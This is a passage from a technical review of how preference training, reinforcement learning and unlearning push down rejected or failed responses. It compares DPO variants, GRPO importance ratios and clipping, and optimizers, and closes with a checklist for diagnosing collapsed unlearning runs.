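Other methods keep all the pairs and limit how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x).$$

The mixture never falls below $1-\lambda$ times the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.69 to the margin, and any further increase must come from the chosen response. Because the margin starts at zero, this bound also means that the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability if the pair's loss never rises above its starting value. Training on small batches lowers the average loss but may raise the loss on some pairs, so their chosen responses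 can fall further.

If $\rho$ is the rejected response's probability relative to the reference model, the mixture multiplies the push on that response by $\lambda\rho/(\lambda\rho + 1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is half of NPO's weight at $b = 1$, so the push on a long response fades very early.

Mouiche and Bahi use a gate instead. They compute $s$, the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities in the rejected response, and minimize

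$$-\log\sigma\left(b\,[d^+ - g\,d^-]\right), \qquad g = \sigma(50\,(s - 0.1)).$$

Training treats the gate $g$ as a constant when computing the gradient. The gate is 0.99 at an average token probability of 20%, 0.5 at 10%, 0.08 at 5% and 0.007 near zero. A second version bases the gate on the least likely tokens, using the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of the average, with a threshold of 0.005.

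The table compares these gates with other methods on Pythia-410M. IPO and Cal-DPO train towards a finite target instead of an ever larger margin, and DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected term by the same coefficient for every pair. Extended fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland's remedy, includes the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning so that they start DPO with a higher probability. All figures are changes in log-probability, or in the margin, from the start of preference training.

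| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, average probability | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, weakest tokens | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

The gates turned a large loss on chosen answers into a small gain and protected most of the unrelated answers. But Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, so a finite target seems to solve much of the problem. Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the chosen answers here.

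Although both are called gates, only the average-probability gate can almost switch off the push on the rejected response. The weakest-token gate never falls below 0.44. Suppose the chosen answer has not moved, the rejected one has fallen by 20, and $b = 0.1$. Without the common factor $b$, DPO's weight is 0.12 on both answers. With the average-probability gate almost closed, the weights are 0.50 on the chosen answer and 0.003 on the rejected one. With the weakest-token gate at its minimum, they are 0.29 and 0.13. The weakest-token gate therefore pushes the rejected response slightly harder than DPO does in this example, and its advantage comes from pushing the chosen answer more than twice as hard.

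This makes it unclear how much the gate's sensitivity to probability matters. The natural comparison would be a constant coefficient of about 0.5 on the rejected term. DPO-Shift uses a common coefficient, but its results are so close to plain DPO's that the coefficient may have been near 1.

Squeezing also varied widely between models. On the same Anthropic data, DPO lowered chosen answers by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it raised them by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B. Gating raised chosen answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. In 32 comparisons, AI judges preferred the gated models' answers 52% to 69% of the time, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, which gives a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the comparisons are not independent.

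*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same loss for models that handle images and text. Its "cooling weight" depends on the average log-probability per token. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the full method scored 74.6 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, compared with 71.1 for DPO and 71.8 for supervised fine-tuning alone. The full method also changes the supervised stage and draws most rejected responses from the model itself, but in the paper's ablations the cooling weight accounted for most of the gain.

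The formula for that supervised stage doesn't match its description in the text, which matters for anyone reproducing it. The text describes a constraint that keeps rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but the formula requires their loss to be at least $C$. Training with the formula is therefore a clipped form of gradient ascent, which lowers the likelihood of rejected responses until their loss reaches $C$ and then stops.

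*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (2025) finds that DPO is sensitive to the model it starts from. It adds a gradient-based term to the loss that pushes up the chosen answer's probability.

### Negatives without a chosen answer

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, showed earlier that a model can learn from rejected responses alone if an anchor holds it near the reference model. Their objective for negatives, which training maximizes, is

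$$-\mathbb{E}_{y^-}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first part is plain gradient ascent on the loss. The KL divergence in the second part grows when the model gives low probability to answers that are likely under the reference model, and $\kappa$ sets its strength.

In the four-option example, suppose D is the only bad answer. The objective is then a sum of log-probabilities, weighted by $\kappa\,p_{\text{ref}}$ for A, B and C and by $0.01\kappa - 1$ for D. At $\kappa = 100$, D's weight is zero, and the optimal anchored model gives 70.7% to A, 20.2% to B, 9.1% to C and nothing to D. D's original 1% is shared among the other answers in proportion to their reference probabilities. One step of plain ascent removed less of D's probability and cut B's by almost a third.

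The right value of $\kappa$ depends on how common bad answers are. If the rejected responses are samples from the reference model, setting $\kappa$ to one divided by the share of bad answers removes them exactly. This gives a $\kappa$ of 100 when 1% of answers are bad and 2 when half are. A larger $\kappa$ leaves some of the bad answers. If $\kappa$ is smaller, the objective may have no maximum, and ascent can keep lowering the rejected logits indefinitely. If the rejected responses come from another source, the reference model may assign them so little probability that the objective has no maximum at any practical value of $\kappa$.

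Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that training on negative examples alone needed the anchor, but training on positive examples alone worked without it. They also found that adding negative examples to positive ones could improve performance and data efficiency on some tasks.

### Which negatives deserve a push

These results are evidence against simply removing negative gradients. Pushing down a bad answer that the model is likely to give frees a useful amount of probability and spreads it over the alternatives, whereas pushing down an answer at 1% frees almost none and disturbs everything else. For this reason, Mouiche and Bahi argue for limiting the push only at low probability. In a later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent", meaning the way training uses ascent. The effect of an answer's probability also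 helps explain why DPO often works better on answers that the model has just written, since those are usually likely.

But a probability gate doesn't address every kind of displacement. In the refusal experiment, the models wrote both answers themselves, so the rejected refusals probably didn't start with low probability. The gate would stay open while training pushed the hidden state away from refusing. Filtering or a supervised term on the chosen answer is better suited to similar pairs, and a gate or a bounded loss to unlikely rejected responses.

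Easy negatives can also weaken the training signal from hard ones. In recommender systems, a loss often compares one chosen item with many rejected ones and averages their margins inside a single sigmoid. With nine easy negatives at a margin of 20 and one hard negative at zero, the average margin is 18, so at $b = 0.1$ the shared weight is 28% of what the hard negative would get alone, before the loss divides it by ten. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that the share of negatives the model rated at least as highly as the chosen item rose from 6.3% to 7.6% during training, even as the loss fell. Their fix is to train only on those negatives, or on the highest-rated group if there are none.

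### What the optimizer adds

*DPO Hyperparameters and Implementation Details*, a repost of the original DPO paper's appendix, lists RMSProp, not Adam, as the default optimizer, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a warm-up over 150 steps, a batch size of 64 and $b = 0.1$. RMSProp has no momentum buffer, so when a gate closes, earlier gradients from the rejected response immediately stop moving the weights.

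Doubling $b$ hardly changes DPO's first steps under Adam or RMSProp, because adaptive optimizers largely cancel a factor that scales the whole loss. Later in training, $b$ matters because it determines which pairs' gradients shrink soonest. A gate keeps its effect under these optimizers because it changes the balance between raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's.

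An adaptive optimizer may also weaken squeezing in the output matrix, which turns the hidden state $h$ into logits. One ascent step on option $y$ changes this matrix in proportion to $(p - e_y)h^\top$, so under SGD the logit of the likeliest other option rises most. The first step of Adam or RMSProp from empty averages keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the logits of all the other options rise equally and their probabilities stay in the same proportions to one another. In the four-option example, bringing D down to 0.2% this way would leave A at 70.6% instead of 80.3%.

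This calculation covers one example, one step and one layer. The gradient passed to earlier layers still weights each option by its probability, so squeezing can occur there regardless of how the output matrix is updated. With low-rank adapters, the output matrix is often frozen, which removes the benefit. Muon would not provide the benefit either, because a one-example gradient has rank one, and equalizing its singular values changes only its length. No experiment seems to have measured squeezing under different optimizers.

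A lower learning rate doesn't prevent squeezing. Ten plain ascent steps at a tenth of the rate bring A to 81.5%, slightly more than one full step does. Lower rates help mainly because the model ends the run closer to where it started.

The only direct comparison of optimizers for DPO here is in *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026), which introduces one of them, Soren. Soren passes each singular value of the gradient through a sigmoid, while Muon sets them all to one. HTMuon, another Muon variant, reshapes them differently. The table shows average scores over six general benchmarks after DPO on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, and after supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B.

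| Optimizer | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| Muon | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| HTMuon | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| Soren | 61.1 | 64.8 |

AdamW came last in both settings by similar gaps, so the other optimizers' advantage probably has little to do with rejected responses. The results don't include the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, which would show whether any optimizer caused less squeezing. They also omit Mistral's scores before DPO, so it's unclear whether AdamW improved the model less than the others did or made it worse.

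It is also unclear why Soren outperforms Muon. The sigmoid maps singular values between 0 and 1 to values between 0.50 and 0.73, so the resulting step is close to a Muon step at a lower learning rate. Part of the difference could come from these shorter steps.

*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) is better designed to separate the effects of momentum and adaptive step sizes. It compares SGD, which has neither, with SGD with momentum, RMSProp, which has only adaptive step sizes, and AdamW, which has both. But it tests them in reinforcement learning, not on preference pairs. There seems to be no similar test for DPO, and none that varies momentum or the learning rate while tracking the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers.

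Recommender researchers encountered a related problem earlier. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) trains on pairs of items with a loss like DPO's but without a reference model, and its original version uses plain SGD. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) treat the optimizer as one of the choices that could affect BPR's performance, with momentum SGD, RMSProp and Adam as alternatives. They also note that as training proceeds, more and more randomly picked negatives are easy ones, which hardly change the model.

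Momentum could make this worse by shrinking the step on a rare hard negative. If easy negatives each contribute a gradient of 0.05 in one direction, momentum of 0.9 builds up a buffer of 0.5. A hard negative with a gradient of 0.5 in the opposite direction then produces a step of only 0.05, a tenth of the step under plain SGD. Adam may do the opposite, since its steps overshoot after a sudden jump in gradient size.

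With so little evidence, there is no strong reason to replace AdamW or RMSProp for preference training. Choosing pairs with clearly different answers, preferring rejected responses that the model might write, and limiting how strongly training lowers the probability of unlikely ones all have better support than changing the optimizer.

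## Training on failed attempts in reinforcement learning

A rejected response in a preference dataset stays the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps making new attempts, so a failed attempt that has become unlikely rarely comes up again, and training rarely lowers its probability further. This limit on negative updates is weaker when training reuses old attempts.

### Fresh attempts bound the push

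Policy-gradient methods raise the expected reward. If a model $\pi_\theta$ samples attempts $y$ at a prompt $x$ and each earns a reward $R$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[(R-c)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $c$ is a baseline. For an attempt that scores below the baseline, this is plain gradient ascent on cross-entropy, scaled by how badly the attempt did.

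Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes the baseline from other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of attempts and gives each one the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The advantages in a group add up to zero. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no gradient.

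In the one-logit model, a wrong answer with probability $p$ appears in a fraction $p$ of fresh attempts, and each appearance pushes on the logit with strength $1-p$. The average push per attempt is therefore $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p=50\%$ to about 0.01 at $p=1\%$. Each negative update is unbounded ascent on its own, but the overall objective, expected reward, has a maximum.

### The importance ratio on old attempts

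Generating attempts takes a large share of the training time, so most systems make several updates with each batch of attempts. By the later updates, the attempts come from an older version of the model, $\beta$. The importance ratio corrects for this:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\beta(y\mid x)}.$$

Multiplying each old attempt's gradient by its ratio $\rho$ gives, on average, the gradient that fresh attempts would give. The push on a failed attempt then has weight $|A|\rho$, which shrinks as the attempt becomes unlikely. The corresponding loss is also $|A|\rho$, which cannot fall below zero. This weighting is close to that of NPO with $b=1$, where the weight is about $2\rho$ when $\rho$ is small.

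Without the ratio, an update on an old failed attempt keeps its full weight. The table compares updates with and without the ratio in the one-logit model, with $|A|=1$ and the gradient size $1-p$ treated as 1.

| Probability falls by a factor of | Time without the ratio | Time with the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 9,999 |

Some methods deliberately omit the ratio. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model diagnose its failed attempts and retry each one from the point where it went wrong, with the diagnosis as guidance. They then delete the guidance from the training text, so the model trains on each retry under a different prompt from the one used to generate it. They therefore consider the ratio unreliable. Without it, only regular replacement of the attempts limits how far training lowers the probability of a failed one.

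### Clipping works differently for successes and failures

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a limit to the ratio, and GRPO uses the same limit for each token. Training maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right),$$

which simplifies to $A\min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon)$ for a success and $-|A|\max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon)$ for a failure. The table shows what happens to a token at the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$.

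| Token from | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, PPO | Pushed up | Pushed up | No push |
| Failure, PPO | No push | Pushed down | Pushed down |
| Either, two-sided mask | No push | Normal push | No push |

If a token in a failed attempt started with a probability of 50%, PPO stops pushing it down once its probability drops below 40%. If other updates have instead raised it to 90%, its ratio is 1.8, and PPO pushes it down with 1.8 times the original weight. PPO sets no upper limit on this weight. The two-sided mask in the last row removes this push, and *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes using such a mask when training on agent tasks.

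Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, but it does not reverse earlier updates or clear the momentum buffer, so the token's probability can keep falling. Suppose a failed token starts at 50% and reaches the clipping limit at 40%, on a step that lowered its logit by 0.05. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the remaining momentum lowers the logit by another 0.45 over later steps, which takes the probability to 30% and the ratio to 0.6. Clipping therefore limits the ratio less tightly than $\epsilon$ suggests.

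### Tapering the weight on failures

Successes do not need the same protection, because raising the log-probability of an old success is ordinary supervised training, whose gradient fades as the answer becomes likely. Multiplying that gradient by the ratio would weaken it when the model has become unlikely to repeat the success. One could instead give successes full weight and multiply only the failures by their ratio, capped at 1.

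*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses an asymmetric, tapered form of importance weighting along these lines. The paper reports that learning stays stable without a KL penalty, even when all attempts come from a fixed dataset. Using both successes and failures improved accuracy and made better use of the data than discarding the failures.

They also found that the baseline matters more than expected on old attempts. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of $c$ gives successes a weight of $1-c$ and failures a weight of $-c$. On fresh attempts, the choice of $c$ affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero. On old attempts without an exact correction, that average is no longer zero, so the baseline determines how much of the dataset acts as negative examples.

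### Over-suppressed failures before a collapse

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested how long a model can learn from the same batch of attempts. A typical GRPO run makes about four updates per batch, and they made 1,024. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was stable but levelled off early, because clipping discarded more and more tokens. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned well at first and then collapsed. With a lower limit of zero, clipping never stops the push on a token from a failed attempt, so only the ratio weakens it.

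Before the collapse, the average ratio on tokens from failed attempts fell sharply, whereas in stable runs it stayed close to 1. Tian and colleagues then looked for failed attempts in which some token's ratio had dropped below 0.0001. Training still collapsed when they left out only the tokens below that threshold, but not when they left out the other tokens that came after the first one below it.

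GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token, given the text before it. If the first token of a failed attempt is now 10,000 times less likely than when the model wrote it, but the second token is as likely as before, given the first, a full correction would give the second token a weight of 0.0001, because the model now almost never reaches that point. GRPO gives it a weight of 1. Gradient ascent therefore continues at full strength on text the model almost never writes, and still changes parameters the model uses for other text.

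This experiment is better evidence than the falling ratio alone, because it changed the training and prevented the collapse. But leaving out only the low-ratio tokens is a weak comparison, since their weights were already close to zero. A stronger control would remove the same number of randomly chosen tokens from failed attempts.

The final method, μ-GRPO, drops a whole failed attempt if any of its tokens falls below the threshold. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

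| Model | Method | Updates per batch | Accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 4 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 1,024 | 41.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | μ-GRPO | 1,024 | 48.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | GRPO | 4 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | GRPO | 1,024 | 41.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | μ-GRPO | 1,024 | 48.2 | 25.9 |

μ-GRPO recovered most or all of the accuracy that GRPO lost on old attempts, while dropping on average between 0.2% and 4% of tokens across five models. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which Tian and colleagues chose on the same benchmarks, so differences of less than a point mean little.

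The threshold has to be very low. Raising it to 0.1 reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 48.0 to 45.2, presumably because the rule discarded useful failures. Removing the upper clipping limit of 5 reduced accuracy to 43.6. That limit affects only successes in PPO's usual formula, so old successes can harm training too. With four updates per batch, the rule never dropped an attempt, which suggests that this kind of over-suppression is mainly a problem when training reuses each attempt many times.

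### Correct answers that lose probability

Negative updates can do harm even on fresh attempts. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight attempts per mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect attempts. For each question, they restored the original model, made one GRPO update and measured how much the log-probability of the correct attempts changed. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero.

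With GRPO, the correct attempts often gained very little probability, and on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, many of them lost probability. Deng and colleagues call this effect "lazy likelihood displacement". Without the negative updates, the gains were much larger, and for many questions they were several times as large. Neither old data nor missing clipping can explain the effect, because the ratio of new to old probabilities is about 1 after a single update.

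Failed attempts at the affected questions were typically almost right. Some contained a mistake near the end, and others had the correct answer in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in a failed attempt the same negative advantage, so it also lowers the probability of the good reasoning before the mistake, even though the correct attempts share that reasoning.

Deng and colleagues show that penalizing a token in a failed attempt does more harm when the model's hidden state and prediction error at that token resemble those in correct attempts. Their fix, NTHR, uses the group's correct attempts to find these tokens and weakens the penalty on them. The most harmful tokens often matched key steps in the correct reasoning. NTHR consistently outperformed GRPO on models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Shi and colleagues address the same problem by excluding the text that a failed attempt shares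 with its retry.

Removing negative updates altogether and training Qwen-Math-1.5B only on successes gave an average score 1.3% lower than GRPO, although it raised the probability of correct attempts more. Making the correct answers a model has already found more likely does not necessarily improve its chance of solving new problems. For some questions, negative updates even raised the probability of correct attempts.

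### Balancing successes against failures

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compare more than twenty ways of weighting attempts by splitting each one into a positive and a negative mass. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and successes and failures have weights $w_S$ and $-w_F$, the masses are

$$m_S = w_S\,p, \qquad m_F = w_F\,(1-p).$$

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation uses $w_S=1-p$ and $w_F=p$, so both masses equal $p(1-p)$.

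On fresh attempts without clipping, the balance matters less than one might expect. The probabilities of success and failure add up to one, so lowering the chance of failure is the same as raising the chance of success. The expected gradient for one problem is

$$w_S\nabla p - w_F\nabla(1-p) = (w_S+w_F)\,\nabla p.$$

Adjusting the balance changes the length of this gradient but not its direction. Any other effect must come from noise in small groups, reused attempts, clipping or the optimizer.

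The same identity shows why training on failures alone can work. Take a one-logit model with a 1% chance of success. Among 100 attempts, the one success pushes the logit up by 0.99, and the 99 failures each push it up by 0.01, for the same total. But a real model can fail in many ways, and suppressing one wrong answer may mostly benefit another. Only the average over many different failures points towards success, so training on failures alone needs large batches, small steps and fresh attempts. The identity no longer holds for stored negatives, which fits the finding by Abdolmaleki and colleagues that learning from negatives alone needed an anchor to a reference model.

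Decugis and colleagues provide indirect evidence from runs that still trained on successes but gave failures more weight. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Meta model with 32 billion on 25,000 programming problems. In one series of runs, they divided the weight on failures by a constant $\delta$, so values below 1 strengthened the negative updates. With $\delta$ below 1, the models learned fast at first, but their rewards later declined, as did the share of problems they could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

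They trace this decline to the output matrix, where most of the weight change lay along a single direction. Failed programs vary much more than correct ones, which resemble one another. Most of the updates from failures therefore cancel when training adds them up, leaving a general push against tokens that are not code. The model quickly learns to avoid those tokens and then has little else to learn from the failures.

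Part of the fast start may simply come from how $\delta=0.5$ scales the gradient. For a problem with a 50% success rate, it makes the expected gradient 1.5 times as long. Adam cancels any scaling shared by all problems, but not the extra weight that this setting gives to easier ones.

The balance also affects entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell faster when successes had more mass, and extra weight on failures kept it high. Decugis and colleagues derive a formula with a term proportional to $m_S-m_F$, but the term's printed sign is wrong, since it would raise entropy when successes dominate. They also found that entropy did not predict learning speed or the diversity of solutions, so high entropy is not a goal in itself.

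Shi and colleagues worry about the opposite extreme. They argue that when most attempts fail, negative updates take probability from the suppressed tokens without directing it anywhere, so it spreads across the vocabulary. They call this "entropy collapse", although the term usually means falling entropy. The squeezing effect concentrates probability instead, so the outcome depends partly on how likely the suppressed tokens were.

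As a remedy, R3L gives each of a group's best attempts a fixed weight of 3. With four successes in eight attempts, this triples the usual GRPO weight of 1. But a single success in 16 attempts already has a GRPO weight of 3.87, which the formula as printed would reduce, so the rule helps successes least when failures are most common. R3L improved on its baselines by 5% to 52% in relative terms, but that result also reflects the guided retries.

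Decugis and colleagues propose FADE, which adjusts the weights on successes and failures during training according to recent entropy and success rates. FADE reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting on the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. They recommend balanced weights early in training and more weight on failures late in training. This seems to conflict with their observation that extra weight on failures speeds up learning at the start and does harm later.

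### SGD against AdamW

*Do We Need Adam?* tests whether momentum and adaptive step sizes help in this setting. It trains two Qwen3 models and a Llama model on mathematics with GRPO, then tests them with answers limited to 3,000 or 8,000 tokens. The table averages the published scores over all three models and both limits.

| | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Same step size for all weights | SGD: 48.4 | SGD with momentum: 46.1 |
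| Adaptive step sizes | RMSProp: 48.7 | AdamW: 47.7 |

The optimizers without momentum did slightly better in both rows. Much of the difference in the SGD row comes from Qwen3-8B at the shorter length, where momentum reduced scores from 57% to 23% on one set of competition problems and from 43% to 20% on another. The same model scored 60% and 53% at the longer length, so it may have run out of space to finish its answers at the shorter one. Without that case, the SGD gap shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.0.

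The comparison is fairer than those that use the same learning rate for every optimizer. SGD used a rate of 0.1, 100,000 times AdamW's. The search for SGD with momentum included 0.01, which offsets momentum's tenfold longer steps. But AdamW was run at only one learning rate, so it may have been slightly under-tuned.

SGD also did well on programming tasks, where Qwen3-1.7B solved 8.7 percentage points more of the problems on the first attempt when trained with SGD than with AdamW. The two optimizers performed similarly under PPO, and in a longer, 500-step run SGD scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower. SGD reduced peak memory for the 1.7-billion-weight model by 15.7 GB.

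The paper's explanation for why adaptive step sizes matter little is less convincing. It reports that the square root of Adam's second-moment estimate varied 22 times less across weights in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. But the gradients were also much smaller in reinforcement learning, and Adam's step sizes depend on relative differences. The paper also found that AdamW's effective learning rates varied across weights by a factor of about 1,000. SGD seems to work despite these differences.

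### Is changing data or the negative sign to blame?

*Do We Need Adam?* attributes the poor results with momentum to changing data. The model's attempts change as it trains, so old gradients may no longer point the right way. At step 50 of training Qwen3-1.7B, the cosine similarity between the momentum buffer and the new gradient was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

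A similarity near zero has other possible explanations. Noisy gradients from different batches are also nearly unrelated, and in that case momentum could help by averaging out the noise. The mix of positive and negative advantages may also matter. Supervised training raises the probability of every example, so gradient contributions from features the examples share, such as their format, add up across batches. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so the contributions from features shared by a group's attempts largely cancel. This could lower the similarity even if the model and its data never changed.

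Developers have already changed their optimizers because of the changing-data argument. *GLM-5* describes resetting the optimizer whenever the system that generates attempts receives new weights, on the grounds that a new source of attempts poses a new optimization problem. It does not compare training with and without resets. Ellis and colleagues found in tests on game-playing agents that full resets did worse than resetting only Adam's step counter.

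Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, used Muon with zero momentum for most of the weights and AdamW for the embeddings and output layer. They wanted to make each update depend only on the current attempts and to save memory. They did not run a controlled comparison of optimizers, and they say their choice is not evidence that zero momentum is best in general. The run was stable, but it also used several other safeguards, including a mask on tokens whose probability had changed too much.

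A change in the data can be enough to make old momentum harmful. In the experiments by Ruscio and colleagues, old gradients damaged earlier skills even though every update was ordinary descent. Gradient ascent on stored failed attempts adds a separate risk, because momentum makes the updates larger when they repeatedly go in the same direction, as in the heavy-ball calculation. No experiment covered here separates these two effects in reinforcement learning.

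A direct test would train on one stored batch of attempts and, separately, on fresh attempts, using successes only, failures only or both. Each combination would run with and without momentum, at equal step lengths. If momentum did harm only on fresh attempts, the cause would probably be the changing data. If it did harm on stored failures but not on stored successes, the cause would probably be the sign of the update.

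Until someone runs that test, SGD without momentum is worth trying when memory is limited, provided its learning rate is tuned separately. With AdamW, there is better evidence for refreshing the attempts often and keeping the importance ratio than for resetting the optimizer. Runs that reuse attempts for hundreds of updates also need a rule for dropping failures that the model now almost never produces.

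## Checking a run and finding the cause of a failure

After a collapse, the forget loss is high and the output is gibberish, whether the cause was the loss function, the optimizer or overlap with retained data. Telling these causes apart requires measurements from before the collapse and a saved checkpoint, so that the last part of the run can be repeated with one thing changed.

### What to log from the first step

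Five quantities are worth recording every few steps:

- the norms of the forget gradient and the retain gradient, each from its own backward pass and before clipping, because their sum can look small when two large gradients cancel
- the weight norms of each layer, with feed-forward and attention layers kept apart, since Garg and colleagues found much faster growth in the former
- the cosine of the angle between the momentum buffer and the current gradient
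- the distance between the current weights and the starting weights
- the average log-probability of a fixed set of texts that belong to neither the forget set nor the retain set.

The code should measure the cosine between the current gradient and the momentum buffer before adding that gradient to the buffer. If successive gradients are pure noise, the cosine should be near zero. But measuring it after the update gives about 0.44 with momentum of 0.9, which looks like agreement between the gradients.

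The weights' distance from their starting point is most useful when plotted against the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps doubles the distance if the steps keep pointing the same way, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if they are mostly noise.

Checking the model on unrelated texts matters because the retain loss can stay low on its training examples while the model gets worse on everything else. A few sampled answers should accompany the numbers. No study seems to have tested which of these measurements gives the earliest warning.

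### From pattern to cause

| Pattern | Likely cause | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Forget loss falls from the start | Sign error | Take a few small plain SGD steps on the forget loss alone |
| Almost no change, then a sudden rise in forget loss | Slow start on memorized text, with too high a learning rate | Restart before the rise at a third of the rate |
| Forget gradient stays large after the answers have become unlikely | Unbounded loss | Switch to a bounded loss from the same checkpoint |
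| Forget gradient fades but the weights keep moving as fast | Adam's rescaling | Lower the learning rate towards zero, or repeat with SGD |
| Damage continues after the forget steps end | Old optimizer state | Start the repair phase with a new optimizer |
| Retain loss rises with forgetting, however small the steps | Overlap between the two sets | Halve the learning rate and compare damage at equal forgetting |
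| Retain loss is low but unrelated text becomes unlikely | Retain set too narrow | Add broader retained text |
| In reinforcement learning, failed attempts have very low importance ratios | Too many updates on old attempts | Generate new attempts more often |

All these tests should compare models that have forgotten the same amount, rather than models trained for the same number of steps. More than one row can apply to a failure, so a successful test shows that a change helps, but not that it removed the only cause.

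### How a shared learning rate misleads

Suppose plain SGD and SGD with momentum of 0.9 each take 100 ascent steps on an answer that is already fairly unlikely. For simplicity, assume the gradient on the answer's logit is 1 at every step. With learning rate $\eta$, plain SGD lowers the logit by $100\eta$, while SGD with momentum, starting from an empty buffer, lowers it by $910\eta$. The table shows the factor by which the answer's probability falls.

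| Learning rate | Plain SGD | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 150 | $6 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 0.0055 | 1.7 | 150 |

Someone who compared the two optimizers at a learning rate of 0.05 would conclude that momentum makes ascent unstable. At 0.0055, they would conclude that plain SGD cannot make the model forget. The two optimizers give the same result when the learning rate is tuned separately for each.

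The learning rate can change which unlearning method performs better. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared RMU with KL Min on models that answer questions about pictures. KL Min combines plain ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on retained data. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

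When nine methods were each tuned separately, gradient difference came first on one model and second on the other, ahead of several newer methods. But on the model where it came first, it still reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained pictures from 72% to 48%.

Tuning can't fix every method. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive links between images and text, includes a learning-rate sweep for a negative-gradient method. Some intermediate rates looked balanced, but every rate that reached the forgetting target also weakened associations the model should have kept. If every rate in a sweep fails this way, the cause is more likely to be the method than the tuning.

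### A small controlled experiment

Testing two losses with each of three optimizers is enough to separate the main causes of a failure. The losses could be gradient difference, which is unbounded, and NPO with the same kind of retain term. The optimizers could be plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and AdamW. Comparing the first two optimizers isolates the effect of momentum, and comparing the last two mainly shows the effect of adaptive step sizes.

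A language model with about one billion weights and the TOFU biographies would keep the cost down. The procedure would be:

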